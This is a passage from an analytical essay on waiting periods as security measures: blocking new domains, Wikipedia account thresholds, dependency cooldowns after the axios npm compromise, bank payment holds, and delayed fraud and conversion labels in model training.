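*Phishing attacks*, an undated analysis by the DNS Research Federation that cites figures from 2022, found that 39% of phishing domains were on a blocklist in less than a day and 63% within four days. These results seem to differ from Mashood and Nabeel's. On the Federation's figures, a four-day block would catch twice the share that a seven-day block catches in Mashood and Nabeel's data.

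Part of the gap comes from how the studies measured elapsed time. DNSRF measured from a domain's registration to its appearance on OpenPhish, a list of phishing sites, whereas Mashood and Nabeel measured up to when VirusTotal first recorded the domain. DNSRF also tried starting from the first DNS activity instead of registration, which raised the share of domains listed within a day from 39% to 49%, and within four days from 63% to 69%. The change is small because 85% of the domains were active within 24 hours of registration.

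The sample probably matters more. DNSRF looked only at phishing, which reaches large numbers of people, some of whom report it. VirusTotal's domains also include ones that control malware, which ordinary users may not notice. DNSRF removed names that someone had registered before, and its oldest domain was only 179 days old, so its data could hardly show the long tail found in the 2026 study. For comparison, DNSRF quotes an earlier Interisle study in which 41% of all domains reported for phishing were used within 14 days of registration. Attackers may also have become slower to use their domains since 2022, but these studies differ too much to show whether they have.

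Foremski and Vixie's older study reports the shortest time of all, a median of four hours and 16 minutes. From December 2017 to May 2018, they tracked 23.8 million new domains of all kinds, not only known bad ones, and checked each 20 times in the week after it was first seen. They counted a domain as dead if it vanished from the DNS or appeared on a blocklist. The median covers only the 9.3% that died within the week. Domains that attackers began to abuse later counted as survivors.

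| Study | Domains | Interval | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mashood and Nabeel | Malicious, under three years old | Registration to VirusTotal | Median 60 days |
| *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* | Phishing, malicious by name | Registration to blocklist | Median 16.3 days |
| DNSRF | Phishing, newly registered | Registration to OpenPhish | 63% within four days |
| Foremski and Vixie | New domains that died within a week | First sighting to death | Median 4.3 hours |

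An operator setting a block should look for the study whose traffic is closest to what the filter will handle. The study that found a four-hour median could not have recorded a time longer than about a week, so its median may overstate how much a short block would catch.

### Most new domains are probably harmless

Tracking all new domains shows how many of them are bad. Foremski and Vixie expected most to be malicious and were surprised that more than 90% survived their first week. Surviving that long does not prove a domain is innocent, since in the 2026 data about 70% of attacker-created domains were identified only after their first week.

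Interisle, which allowed more time, found that 10% of the 85 million domains registered in 2025 under generic endings (those that don't belong to a country) were on a blocklist by May 2026. It projects that this will reach 12% by the end of 2026. It then raises the estimate to 20% by adding two domains for every three on the lists, because a study by ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain system, found roughly that many unlisted domains in the same registration batches. On an ICANN mailing list, karl (2026) objected that a blocklist entry is closer to hearsay than to proof that a domain is malicious. If he is right, the true share could be lower than the lists suggest.

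Larger figures usually depend on a wider definition of "bad". In *Newly Registered Domains* (2019), Palo Alto Networks reported that over 70% of new domains were malicious, suspicious or "not safe for work", and recommended blocking new domains. Only 1.27% were classed as malicious. The suspicious ones included parked domains, which display a placeholder page, and sites with too little content to judge, as is to be expected of new sites.

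If 10–20% of new domains are malicious, blocking every new domain blocks between four and nine harmless ones for each malicious one. This ratio overstates the nuisance, because blocking a domain that nobody uses yet harms nobody. *MANTIS* reports an average of about two days from registration to first lookup for malicious domains and ten for harmless ones. As a rough estimate, if each kind has a constant daily chance of coming into use, then out of 1,000 new domains, 100 of them malicious, about 39 malicious and 86 harmless ones would be in use by the end of the first day. After a week, about 97 malicious and 453 harmless ones would be in use.

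So even on the first day, about two-thirds of the active domains a block stops would be harmless, and after a week more than four-fifths would be. If 20% of new domains are malicious, the harmless share on the first day drops to about half. Because these shares count domains rather than messages, most of the messages a mail server refuses could still be bad. One spam domain may appear in a million messages, while a new bakery's domain appears in twelve.

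Blocking new domains still affects many harmless ones. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Updates* (2026) counted 57.1 million new domains between April and September 2026, or about 312,000 a day. At that rate, a filter that blocks domains for their first 24 hours would be blocking about 312,000 at any moment. A seven-day block would cover 2.2 million and a 60-day block 18.7 million, of which perhaps 15 to 17 million would be harmless. Spamhaus also listed 3.37 million domains as malicious or suspicious in those six months. That equals about 6% of the number of new domains, but it is not the share of new domains that are bad, because some listed domains were older and some bad new ones had not yet been listed.

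Blocking a new domain for a day does not harm most honest owners, but a 60-day block would stop a shop from sending receipts for its first two months, and a charity that registers a domain after an earthquake would miss the period when people donate. These owners can't quickly show that they are honest, because the block also prevents the ordinary use that would provide evidence.

A filter can spare some harmless new domains by combining age with other facts, such as the domain's ending. In Interisle's data, 4.9% of the .com domains registered in 2025 were malicious and on a blocklist by the end of April 2026, compared with 34.6% of new .top domains. Blocking only new .top domains for their first week would delay about two harmless domains for each malicious one, compared with about 19 for .com. This is more efficient, but it delays honest .top owners because of what other people do with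 .top domains.

Age filters also miss the phishing that comes from hacked websites, many of which are years old. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) counted 1.13 million domains reported for phishing between May and July 2026 and classed 81% of them as maliciously registered. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) put the share in recent years at about three-quarters. The rest, a fifth to a quarter, are domains that attackers took over.

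### Account age

Websites face the same problem with user accounts, which are often free and take a minute to create. English Wikipedia lets newcomers edit most articles immediately, but they can't create articles directly, rename pages or edit articles lightly protected against vandalism until their account is "autoconfirmed", which normally requires it to be four days old and have ten edits. For people who connect through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, the threshold is 90 days and 100 edits. Editing articles on the most disputed subjects, such as the Arab–Israeli conflict, requires 30 days and 500 edits.

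Every edit is public, and volunteers patrol recent changes and block vandals. The ten required edits give these volunteers something to judge, and the four-day wait gives them time to judge it. With only the wait, an account could sit unused until it qualified. If ten edits were enough, a vandal could make them in five minutes and start renaming pages. However, the edits can be trivial, so the lower threshold mostly stops people who act on impulse and gives little protection against anyone willing to plan four days ahead.

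Wikipedia tested the effects of one of these restrictions for six months from September 2017, when it let only autoconfirmed users create articles. Before then, any registered user could. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, found no significant fall in the share of new editors who stayed. More newcomers sent their drafts to volunteers for review instead, which gave the volunteers more work. The community made the restriction permanent in 2018.

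### Why cheap identities make newcomers suspect

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick explained in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) why communities keep adopting rules like these. They modelled a large population in which strangers repeatedly meet in pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see a name's history, but anyone can freely drop a name and return under a new one.

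Suppose two cooperators earn 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1. If people trust newcomers, a cheat can earn 2 every round by changing names each time, while an honest player earns only 1, so cooperation collapses. It can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by cooperating in their first round while established players cheat them. Someone who cheats now earns 1 more than by cooperating, but returns as a newcomer and loses 1 in a round that would otherwise have earned 1. This leaves them 2 worse off in that later round, so the expected loss from cheating exceeds the gain for anyone with a better than even chance of playing another round.

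Honest newcomers face these dues too, which wastes some cooperation. But Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large, players eventually leave, and people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than the one with dues. Newcomers are therefore distrusted because names are easy to replace, and a community can't remove that distrust just by deciding to be more welcoming. Paul Vixie reached a similar position from practice, arguing in Dark Reading's *'Short, Brutal Lives'* (2018) that every new domain, good or bad, should spend time in a "penalty box".

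In the model, the wait works by making a fresh start less worthwhile, even if nobody learns anything about the newcomer in the meantime. A fee could do the same without any delay, but Friedman and Resnick point out that it would shut out honest people who expect to gain little from joining.

There is some evidence that lower prices attract malicious registrations. Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, compared registrars and domain endings and found that each dollar off the registration fee was associated with 49% more malicious phishing domains. They counted only domains blocklisted within 90 days of registration, so their result concerns attackers who want disposable names, not those who hold on to them. Freenom, which gave away domains under .tk and several other endings, stopped doing so in early 2023. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* counted 10,931 malicious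 .tk domains in 2022 and 52 in the first ten months of 2024. But malicious registrations under China's .cn more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, so at least some attackers may have moved to other endings.

Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is a free pseudonym that its owner can't replace. A trusted intermediary would issue each person one pseudonym for a given community, using encryption so that even the intermediary could not tell which pseudonym belonged to whom. Cheaters would then be unable to shed a bad reputation, so the community could more safely trust newcomers.

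Domains have nothing like this, but in January 2026 ICANN began work on a policy that would require a registrar that finds a malicious domain to check others linked to the same customer, account or infrastructure. Spamhaus supports the plan but expects resellers to be a problem, because a registrar that sells through one may know very little about who the customer is.

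## Waiting periods for new software releases

Waiting a week catches a much larger share of malicious software releases than of malicious domains. One reason is probably that analysts can examine an entire release as soon as it is published, whereas a newly registered domain often gives them nothing to examine.

Most programs consist largely of code that other people wrote. A developer who needs to send web requests or parse dates adds a dependency, which is a package from a registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A package manager downloads it, along with the packages it depends on. Datadog Security Labs explained in *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) that a JavaScript application can have hundreds or thousands of these indirect dependencies, and that developers never look at most of them. Publishing a new version takes seconds, and anyone can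 install it immediately.

### From a stolen account to an infected build

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. It has more than 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. On 31 March 2026 an attacker used its lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions.

The attacker gained access to the maintainer's computer through impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a video meeting, according to the maintainer's description, which Solar Designer (2026) relayed in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* reports that the attacker then changed the email address on the npm account to lock the owner out.

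The malicious code was in a separate package, plain-crypto-js, whose name imitates a popular library. Endor Labs' *npm axios compromise* lists its first version at 05:57 UTC on 30 March and a second, 4.2.1, at 23:59. Axios 1.14.1 followed at 00:21 on 31 March, and 0.30.4, for users of an older line of axios, at 01:00. Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* compares 1.14.1 with the previous version and reports that all 85 source files were identical. The only change was an added line that listed plain-crypto-js as a dependency, so a developer who reviewed only axios's own code would have found nothing wrong.

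Other people's computers then fetched the new version automatically, because projects often specify a range of versions, such as "1.0.0 or any later compatible release". From 00:21, a fresh installation with such a range could pick 1.14.1. The package manager also installed plain-crypto-js and ran its installation script, so a computer could be infected without anyone running axios. The script downloaded a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the computer.

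OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how an automated workflow for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran the compromised axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies those applications as genuine. OpenAI concluded that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It blamed the workflow's configuration, which identified a component by a floating tag (a label that can later point to different code) and set no minimum age for new packages.

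npm removed both versions after about three hours. The attacker had also taken over the maintainer's account on GitHub, the site that hosts axios's code, and used it to delete a report of the compromise, according to Safety's *Axios NPM package has been compromised and is installing malware*. Another contributor was trying to respond but lacked the rights to shut the account out, and had to ask npm's staff for help.

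### What a cooldown changes

A dependency cooldown is a rule that makes a package manager or update tool ignore releases younger than a set age. It doesn't protect the maintainer's account, but with a one-day cooldown, a project that requested any compatible version of axios at 2 a.m. on 31 March would have received an earlier, clean one. npm removed version 1.14.1 before it was old enough to install. The cooldown would also have blocked plain-crypto-js, since its first version was only 18 hours old when the attack on axios began.

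Cooldowns matter more as AI coding agents take over choosing packages. An agent may add several dependencies in a few minutes with nobody watching. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) found that agents install Python packages without inspecting their contents, and that no agent runs a security tool on them first.

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, without mentioning any dependency. One agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Whenever they added the expected npm or PyPI package, they took the latest release or allowed it, largely because the usual installation commands look it up. This is normally good practice, but an agent that added axios this way during those three hours would probably have installed the trojan. A cooldown in the package manager's settings applies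 to an agent's commands as well as a person's, whether or not the agent is suspicious.

### How long malicious releases last

In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Willison (2025) credits William Woodruff with naming the practice. Woodruff looked at ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a more detailed count, reconstructing 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI, with 41 malicious releases in all. In each incident, an attacker used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages.

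These releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown, so it counts as a failure for any waiting period. The other 40 were each online for at most 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would have worked as well as a seven-day one.

Santos-Grueiro also examined 4,229 malicious npm versions that had public security advisories, and measured how soon after publication each advisory appeared.

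| Length of wait | Reconstructed releases kept out (of 41) | Malicious npm versions with an advisory by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |
| 365 days | 40 | over 99% |

Most of the benefit in both columns comes from the first day of waiting. The advisory figures probably understate the benefit, because npm often removes a release before anyone publishes an advisory about it. Even so, the 83% after a week is far higher than the roughly 30% for attacker-created domains.

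Campaigns vary widely around this average. In a subset of 507 versions, most of them from two campaigns, only 48% had an advisory after a week. An operator who expects a seven-day wait to stop 83% of attacks could therefore be badly wrong about the next campaign.

More fundamentally, both samples contain only malicious releases that somebody found, so 40 out of 41 is not the chance that a seven-day wait will stop the next attack. The 12 incidents also exclude attacks by people with legitimate publishing rights, such as the one who won the trust of xz's maintainer before planting a backdoor in the compression tool.

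The attacks in the sample also date from a time when few projects waited, so attackers had little reason to plan for a delay. Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to postpone the harmful behaviour until the cooldown has passed, and notes that code which does nothing during installation takes longer to discover. Such an attacker must still get the code past every scanner for the whole wait and hope that the account's rightful owner doesn't notice an unfamiliar release. This is possible, but harder than what the axios attacker did.

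Checking how a release was published could catch some malicious releases that a short wait misses. Many projects publish through an automated process that leaves a record on the registry, and an attacker who publishes directly from a stolen account may leave no such record. The package manager pnpm has an optional policy that refuses a release with weaker publication records than an earlier one. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, it flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but these included all five that a one-day wait would have let through, so the two together would have stopped every release in the sample. However, the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the policy by adding records of their own, and would have had a reason to if more people had been using it.

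### Settings and defaults

Cooldowns differ in what they do when no acceptable version is old enough. If a project requires exactly axios 1.14.1 an hour after its release, a strict cooldown makes the installation fail. A loose one installs it anyway, on the assumption that a working installation is more important. Since version 11, pnpm has had a one-day cooldown by default, but in loose mode. According to the pnpm 11.1.3 release notes, loose mode adds the young version to a list of exemptions and lets the installation proceed. From 11.1.3 on, a user who sets the cooldown explicitly gets strict mode, even if they also choose one day. Santos-Grueiro recommends this explicit setting, and the figures of 36 and 40 assume it.

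Most popular tools gained a cooldown setting within a few months. Willison's *5 posts tagged "dependency-cooldowns"* lists pnpm and Yarn in September 2025, Bun in October, Deno and uv in December, pip in January 2026 and npm in February. In most of them, the user had to turn it on. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, had offered an optional cooldown since July 2025 and made three days the default on 14 July 2026. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), the short delay gives maintainers and the community time to catch a bad release. The default delays only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer who types an installation command can still get a release that is ten minutes old unless the package manager applies its own cooldown.

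Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, before the default changed, only 135 of them (9%) had adopted a cooldown. Adoption rose fastest in March and April, possibly in part because of axios. Projects with more contributors, more update proposals and a published security policy were more likely to adopt one. No project gave up its cooldown entirely, and the few removals followed technical problems.

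Seven days was the most common choice, at 64% of the settings that specified a general delay. This may be due more to the tools than to any calculation by the maintainers. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checker such as zizmor, which by default flags any Dependabot cooldown shorter than seven days. Tanaka and colleagues saw six projects lengthen their delay, all from three or four days to seven. They stress that neither the seven-day custom nor GitHub's three-day default has been shown to be optimal. Santos-Grueiro's reconstructed incidents give no reason to prefer seven days to three, while the advisory data suggest that the longer wait might catch a few percent more.

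A cooldown also protects only the computers that have it. After the axios attack, OpenAI began introducing a minimum release age across the company. In May 2026 attackers compromised packages from TanStack, another set of JavaScript libraries, and infected the devices of two OpenAI employees, which had not yet received the new settings. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says those settings would have prevented the download.

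### If everyone waits, who finds the fault?

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to get hacked first. On this view, those who have not configured a cooldown act as unpaid testers, and everyone else is warned when they are hacked. If they all waited seven days too, the attack would be discovered seven days later, a weakness that greylisting shares.

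Defenders of cooldowns usually reply that security companies find malicious packages by scanning them, so nobody has to be harmed first. In a forum discussion of quad's post *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, several programmers argued that these companies have a strong incentive to work quickly because a discovery brings them publicity. A cooldown also gives maintainers time to notice that somebody has published in their name. If everyone waited, scanners and maintainers would still see the release on its first day.

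The axios attack supports this reply. According to Briefly's *Axios npm Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, a news summary, a scanner run by the security company Socket flagged plain-crypto-js 4.2.1 within six minutes. If that is correct, the first warning came at about 00:05, a quarter of an hour before the first malicious version of axios existed, so it didn't depend on any axios user being infected. npm took another three hours to remove the releases, and people who installed axios in the meantime got the trojan. Waiting would have let them benefit from Socket's discovery.

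One fast detection doesn't show that scanners find most attacks, and neither Santos-Grueiro nor Tanaka and colleagues measured who first reported them. The reply is convincing for code that downloads a trojan during installation, which a scanner can observe by installing the package on an isolated computer. It's weaker for code that activates only on a particular company's servers, because the first evidence of an attack may well come from a victim. quad also doubts that publicity will keep people scanning obscure packages. Others in the discussion answered that once a scanner exists, running it on less popular packages takes little extra effort.

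quad's alternative is a phased rollout, in which a small share of projects receives a release first and others follow in stages. Somebody still goes early, but the burden no longer falls on whoever happens to install first, which quad says is often people in the Asia-Pacific region and automated jobs scheduled for midnight UTC. Registries would go on listing every version as usual, and each project's own tools would decide when to take it. Critics replied that this would be complicated to build, and that it is always safer for a project to move itself to a later stage. If enough projects did so, the early group would become too small to find anything. A commenter on *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argued that cooldowns already produce a gradual rollout, because people choose different lengths, and that they need no coordination.

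The free-rider essay proposes an upload queue. The registry would hold each new release for a few days, during which scanners and volunteer testers could examine it and the registry could notify all the maintainers. Nobody else could install it until the wait ended. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" edition. A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns and make sure that somebody could inspect each release during the wait. But the registry would have to run the queue and decide which urgent releases could skip it. The essay suggests charging companies for faster review, and notes that npm belongs to Microsoft, which can presumably afford the staff.

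### Delayed security fixes

A cooldown does the most harm when the new release fixes a vulnerability. Willison points out that each hour of delay then gives attackers another hour to exploit the flaw. In the waiting formula, the harm from a day's delay is much higher in this case, and the best wait may be zero.

Dependabot exempts security updates from the waiting period and proposes them immediately. Such an exemption should require an advisory that someone other than the package's publisher has reviewed. Otherwise, an attacker could skip the wait by labeling a malicious release a security fix. The drawback is that security fixes without an advisory have to wait along with routine updates.

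Some projects also exempt particular packages, though Tanaka and colleagues found only five settings with such a list. The reasons included trusting packages from the project's own organisation and wanting immediate fixes for cryptographic libraries. Santos-Grueiro's work on pnpm's publication-record policy shows how a broad exemption can be dangerous. That policy blocks axios 0.30.3, a legitimate release, and a user who responds by exempting all of axios will also admit the attacker's release, 0.30.4. Exempting only the exact version avoids this, and the same precaution makes sense for a cooldown.

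For routine updates, a delay of a few days matters less than it may seem, because most projects are already far behind. Sharma and colleagues cite an industry report in which the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version. They also found that the agents often relied on memory when no installation command looked up the version. The Claude agent declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it added the expected dependency, and the DeepSeek agent in 39%. Both did so in every run that involved GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated workflows, where they wrote floating tags such as version 4 of a component whose latest release was 7.0.1. An old version passes any waiting period, but it may contain flaws that attackers have known about for years.

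Sharma and colleagues' remedy is a program called YUL, which checks each dependency an agent declares and rejects it if it excludes the latest release. With YUL, the agents corrected 93% and 96% of their outdated choices. But always requiring the latest release is the opposite of a cooldown. During the three hours of the axios attack, this rule would have rejected the clean version 1.14.0 and required the compromised 1.14.1. A safer checker would require the newest release that has passed the cooldown, except when an advisory lists a newer one as the fix.

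## Payment holds and fraud labels that arrive late

A scanner can examine a new software release within minutes, but a bank transfer contains only an amount, two accounts and perhaps a short message. A payment to a fraudster can look just like a payment to a builder. The evidence that would distinguish them is usually in the payer's explanation of the payment or the history of the receiving account, and a hold gives the bank time to collect it.

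### What a bank can learn during a hold

The owner of a stolen card never agreed to the thief's payment and will probably complain after noticing it. Authorised push payment (APP) fraud is harder to detect because the fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. The victim usually still believes the story when the payment leaves, so waiting without contacting them may produce no complaint. A phone call from the bank or a conversation with a relative might prompt one. The receiving bank may also have useful information, for example that the payee's account opened last week and has already taken money from six strangers.

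How soon victims discover a scam depends on the kind of scam. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a study for Britain's payments regulator, notes that people who pay for goods that don't exist find out when nothing arrives, while victims of investment fraud may believe in the investment for months or years. A marketplace that holds a seller's money until the parcel is due will therefore catch a seller who ships nothing, but a hold of that length would do little about a fake pension fund.

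### Rules in Britain, Singapore and India

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lets British banks delay a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer brought it about by fraud or dishonesty. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day and end the delay by the end of the fourth business day. People often call this a 72-hour power because it adds three business days to the usual limit of one.

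The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the payee's bank. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) adds that a bank must send the payment as soon as its enquiries clear it, rather than wait for the fourth day. The bank also owes the customer any interest or late fees that the delay causes, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

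Banks may also use the hold to talk the payer out of the payment. Some firms told the FCA that this matters because a payer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by sending the money through another bank.

Singapore's rule depends on how much money leaves an account rather than on whether the bank suspects fraud. Malay Mail (2025) reported that from 15 October 2025 the major retail banks would apply it to accounts holding at least S$50,000. If a transfer would bring the total leaving within 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank blocks it or holds it for a day. Fintech News Singapore explains that the bank notifies the customer, who can cancel the transfer, and otherwise releases the money automatically. Regular bill payments are exempt, and a customer in a hurry can verify a transfer at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone. According to OCBC's customer page, *Shared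 Responsibility Framework*, nobody can opt out.

This hold relies on the customer to reconsider, and it covers only rapid withdrawals. A scammer could take S$49,000 from an account of S$100,000 on the first day and S$25,000 on the second without triggering it. The remaining balance would then be too low for the rule to apply, but the victim would have had two days to notice.

India's central bank has proposed a much shorter delay. Its April paper suggested a one-hour lag on account-to-account transfers above 10,000 rupees, or about $108 (Reuters, *India mulls payment lags, checks for senior citizens as digital fraud rises*, 2026). The lag would apply to new payees, and the sender could cancel during it (Moneylife, *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards*). The bank argued that card networks can reverse a disputed payment but account transfers have no comparable safeguard (reproduced in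 Onmanorama, 2026). It also argued that a short delay can break the fraudster's psychological hold on the victim.

An hour may not be enough if the fraudster stays on the phone throughout. A further draft in November would let account holders choose somebody they trust to approve transfers within an hour, and would require banks to offer an emergency stop switch, according to the Hindi news site Jagran (2026). The proposed rules would start in 2027.

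### The fake-cheque scam

The fake-cheque scam works because banks sometimes release money before they know whether a cheque is good. Suppose a buyer sends a $2,000 cheque for a $300 sofa, apologises for the mistake, and asks the seller to forward the extra $1,700 to a removal firm. American banks generally have to let customers spend deposited money within a day or two, but a good forgery can take weeks to come back unpaid. The seller sees $2,000 in the account, concludes the cheque was good, and forwards the $1,700. When the cheque bounces, the bank takes back the $2,000, and the seller has lost $1,700 and possibly the sofa.

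The seller has treated the available balance as proof that the cheque is good. But funds from good and bad cheques become available on the same day, so availability is no evidence either way (the likelihood ratio is 1). The fraud depends on the bank finding out that the cheque is bad only after the seller has sent a payment that nobody can reverse. Banks could hold the funds from every cheque for a month, but people who live on their wages could not wait that long.

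### Little evidence on what holds achieve

Nobody seems to have measured how much fraud the British power prevents. Frontier Economics studied a different rule, which took effect three weeks earlier, in October 2024, and requires banks to reimburse most victims of APP fraud. In the following year, losses were 21%, or about £73 million, below their 2023 level. Frontier attributes at least part of this fall to the reimbursement rule. Holds may also have contributed, but these figures don't separate the two effects.

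The effect on honest payers is also unknown. Banks told Frontier Economics that they were freezing more payments, and one worried about businesses that couldn't pay their staff on time. But the banks supplied no comparable data on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. The FCA expects them to record the length and outcome of every delay, so they may have this data. The ombudsman who handles customers' disputes with banks reported relatively few complaints about delays.

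Fintech News Singapore reported that newspaper readers had objected to the checks, one because of a hold on a transfer to the customer's own account elsewhere. No figures seem to have been published in Singapore for fraud prevented or legitimate payments delayed.

### Pending labels

Banks also score each payment for risk, using models trained on past payments labelled as fraudulent or honest. For card payments, the fraud label usually comes from the cardholder, often through a chargeback, a demand to reverse the payment. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in one real system. 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

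The bank's records show a fraudulent payment as legitimate until somebody complains. This is a pending label, which marks a case as good only because evidence of a problem has not yet had time to arrive.

Let p be the share of payments that are fraudulent, and F(e) the share of those frauds that somebody has reported by the time the payment is e days old. Assume nobody reports an honest payment. A payment without a report is then either honest, with probability 1 − p, or an unreported fraud, with probability p(1 − F(e)). These add up to 1 − pF(e), so

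P(fraud | no report by age e) = p(1 − F(e)) / (1 − pF(e))

This is the earlier formula for a clean record, with S_bad equal to 1 − F and S_good equal to 1.

If p is 1% and F is 0.5, the share of payments labelled honest that are actually fraudulent is 0.005/0.995, or about 0.503%. Out of a million payments, 10,000 are fraudulent and victims have reported 5,000 of them. The other 5,000 are among the 995,000 payments labelled honest. So 99.5% of the labels are correct, but half the frauds are labelled honest, and a model trained on these labels will learn that fraud is half as common as it is.

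The error is worse when some frauds surface more slowly than others. Suppose fake shops and fake investments each account for 1% of the payments in their category. After a month, victims have reported 90% of the shop frauds and 10% of the investment frauds. The labels then show fraud rates of 0.9% and 0.1%, and a model trained on them treats investment payments as one-ninth as likely to be fraudulent, although the true rates are equal.

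Some victims never report the fraud. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) mentions that cardholders rarely check their statements, and Frontier Economics cites a survey in which only half of APP victims sought reimbursement. If half of all victims never report, F can't rise above 0.5, and the risk in the example never falls below 0.503%.

Pending labels also explain a public disagreement about British fraud. On the day Frontier Economics published its finding of a 21% fall, UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, pointed to its own figures, in which APP fraud rose 19% in 2025. Frontier dated each scam by the payment, while UK Finance used the date the bank closed the claim. Many of UK Finance's 2025 cases were therefore older scams that victims had only just discovered. UK Finance objected that payment dates undercount recent investment and romance scams,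 whose victims may not yet know they were defrauded.

Frontier Economics partly allowed for late reporting by counting, in every period, only scams that victims reported within six months. That window captured 80% of the reported value for April to December 2023. The comparison is fair if that share stayed the same. If victims began reporting more slowly, that would explain part of the fall, but the share would have had to drop to about 63% to explain all of it. Such a large change in two years seems unlikely, though nobody can rule it out yet. Many investment claims take 18 months or longer, so a fuller count of scams from September 2025 won't be possible until at least spring 2027.

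### Fresh labels or mature ones

Anyone who trains a fraud model has to choose between recent examples and accurate labels. Most of the frauds among yesterday's payments are still labelled honest. After six months the labels are much better, but criminals may have stopped committing those frauds. Waiting ten days is a tolerable compromise for card fraud, but for APP scams even six months leaves a fifth of the reported value missing.

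*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* describes how Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues made use of the labels that arrive early. Each day the model raises alerts, and investigators have time to check only a limited number of them. Those checks quickly produce a small set of reliable labels. The other payments are labeled only after a fixed delay, when the bank assumes that any without a complaint were legitimate.

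If a developer pools the two sets, the many old labels outweigh the few new ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues got better results by training one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed ones, then combining their scores. The investigators' labels are also biased, because investigators check only the transactions the model flags, so these labels provide little information about the kinds of fraud it misses.

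*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* proposes using a second model to reassess a payment in light of later transactions on the same card. Within a day, more than 90% of accounts had at least one further transaction, and 70% of the compromised cards were still in use. The reassessment comes too late to stop the first fraud, but the bank could block the card sooner.

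### Learning from conversions that haven't happened yet

Online advertisers have a similar problem, but their late labels record purchases rather than fraud. They want to predict which clicks lead to a purchase, called a conversion, and the purchase may come days later. In 2014 Olivier Chapelle proposed a way to use recent clicks without treating every missing purchase as a failure. As Ktena and colleagues (2019) explain in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, the method fits two models together. One estimates the probability p(x) that a click with features x will ever convert, and the other estimates how long a conversion takes.

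Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution with a rate λ(x). The probability of seeing no purchase by age e is then

1 − p(x) + p(x) exp(−λ(x)e)

This is the denominator of the pending-label formula, 1 − pF(e), with F(e) = 1 − exp(−λe). During training, a click from a minute ago with no purchase hardly changes the estimate of p, while one from several months ago counts almost fully as a failure. After training, the developer keeps the conversion model and discards the delay model.

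Real delays need not follow an exponential distribution, and *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a later version by Yoshikawa and Imai that does not assume they do. *Follow the Prophet* also points out that such methods are hard to use when a model trains continuously on a stream of new data. To address this, Ktena and colleagues labelled every click a failure immediately and, if a purchase followed, added a second copy labelled as a success.

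The false failures lower the apparent conversion rate by a predictable amount. If 100 of 1,000 clicks convert, the stream eventually contains 1,100 records, of which 100 are successes, so the apparent rate b is 9.1%. The true rate is b/(1 − b), which is 10%. This correction is exact only once all the purchases have arrived.

Later researchers added a short wait before the first label, so that fewer labels need correcting. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) also feeds in clicks confirmed as failures, because adding copies of only the successes changes the mix of data the model sees. In tests on advertising data, *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) found that even a model given the final labels did somewhat worse on slow conversions than on fast ones, so slow conversions also seem to be harder to recognise.

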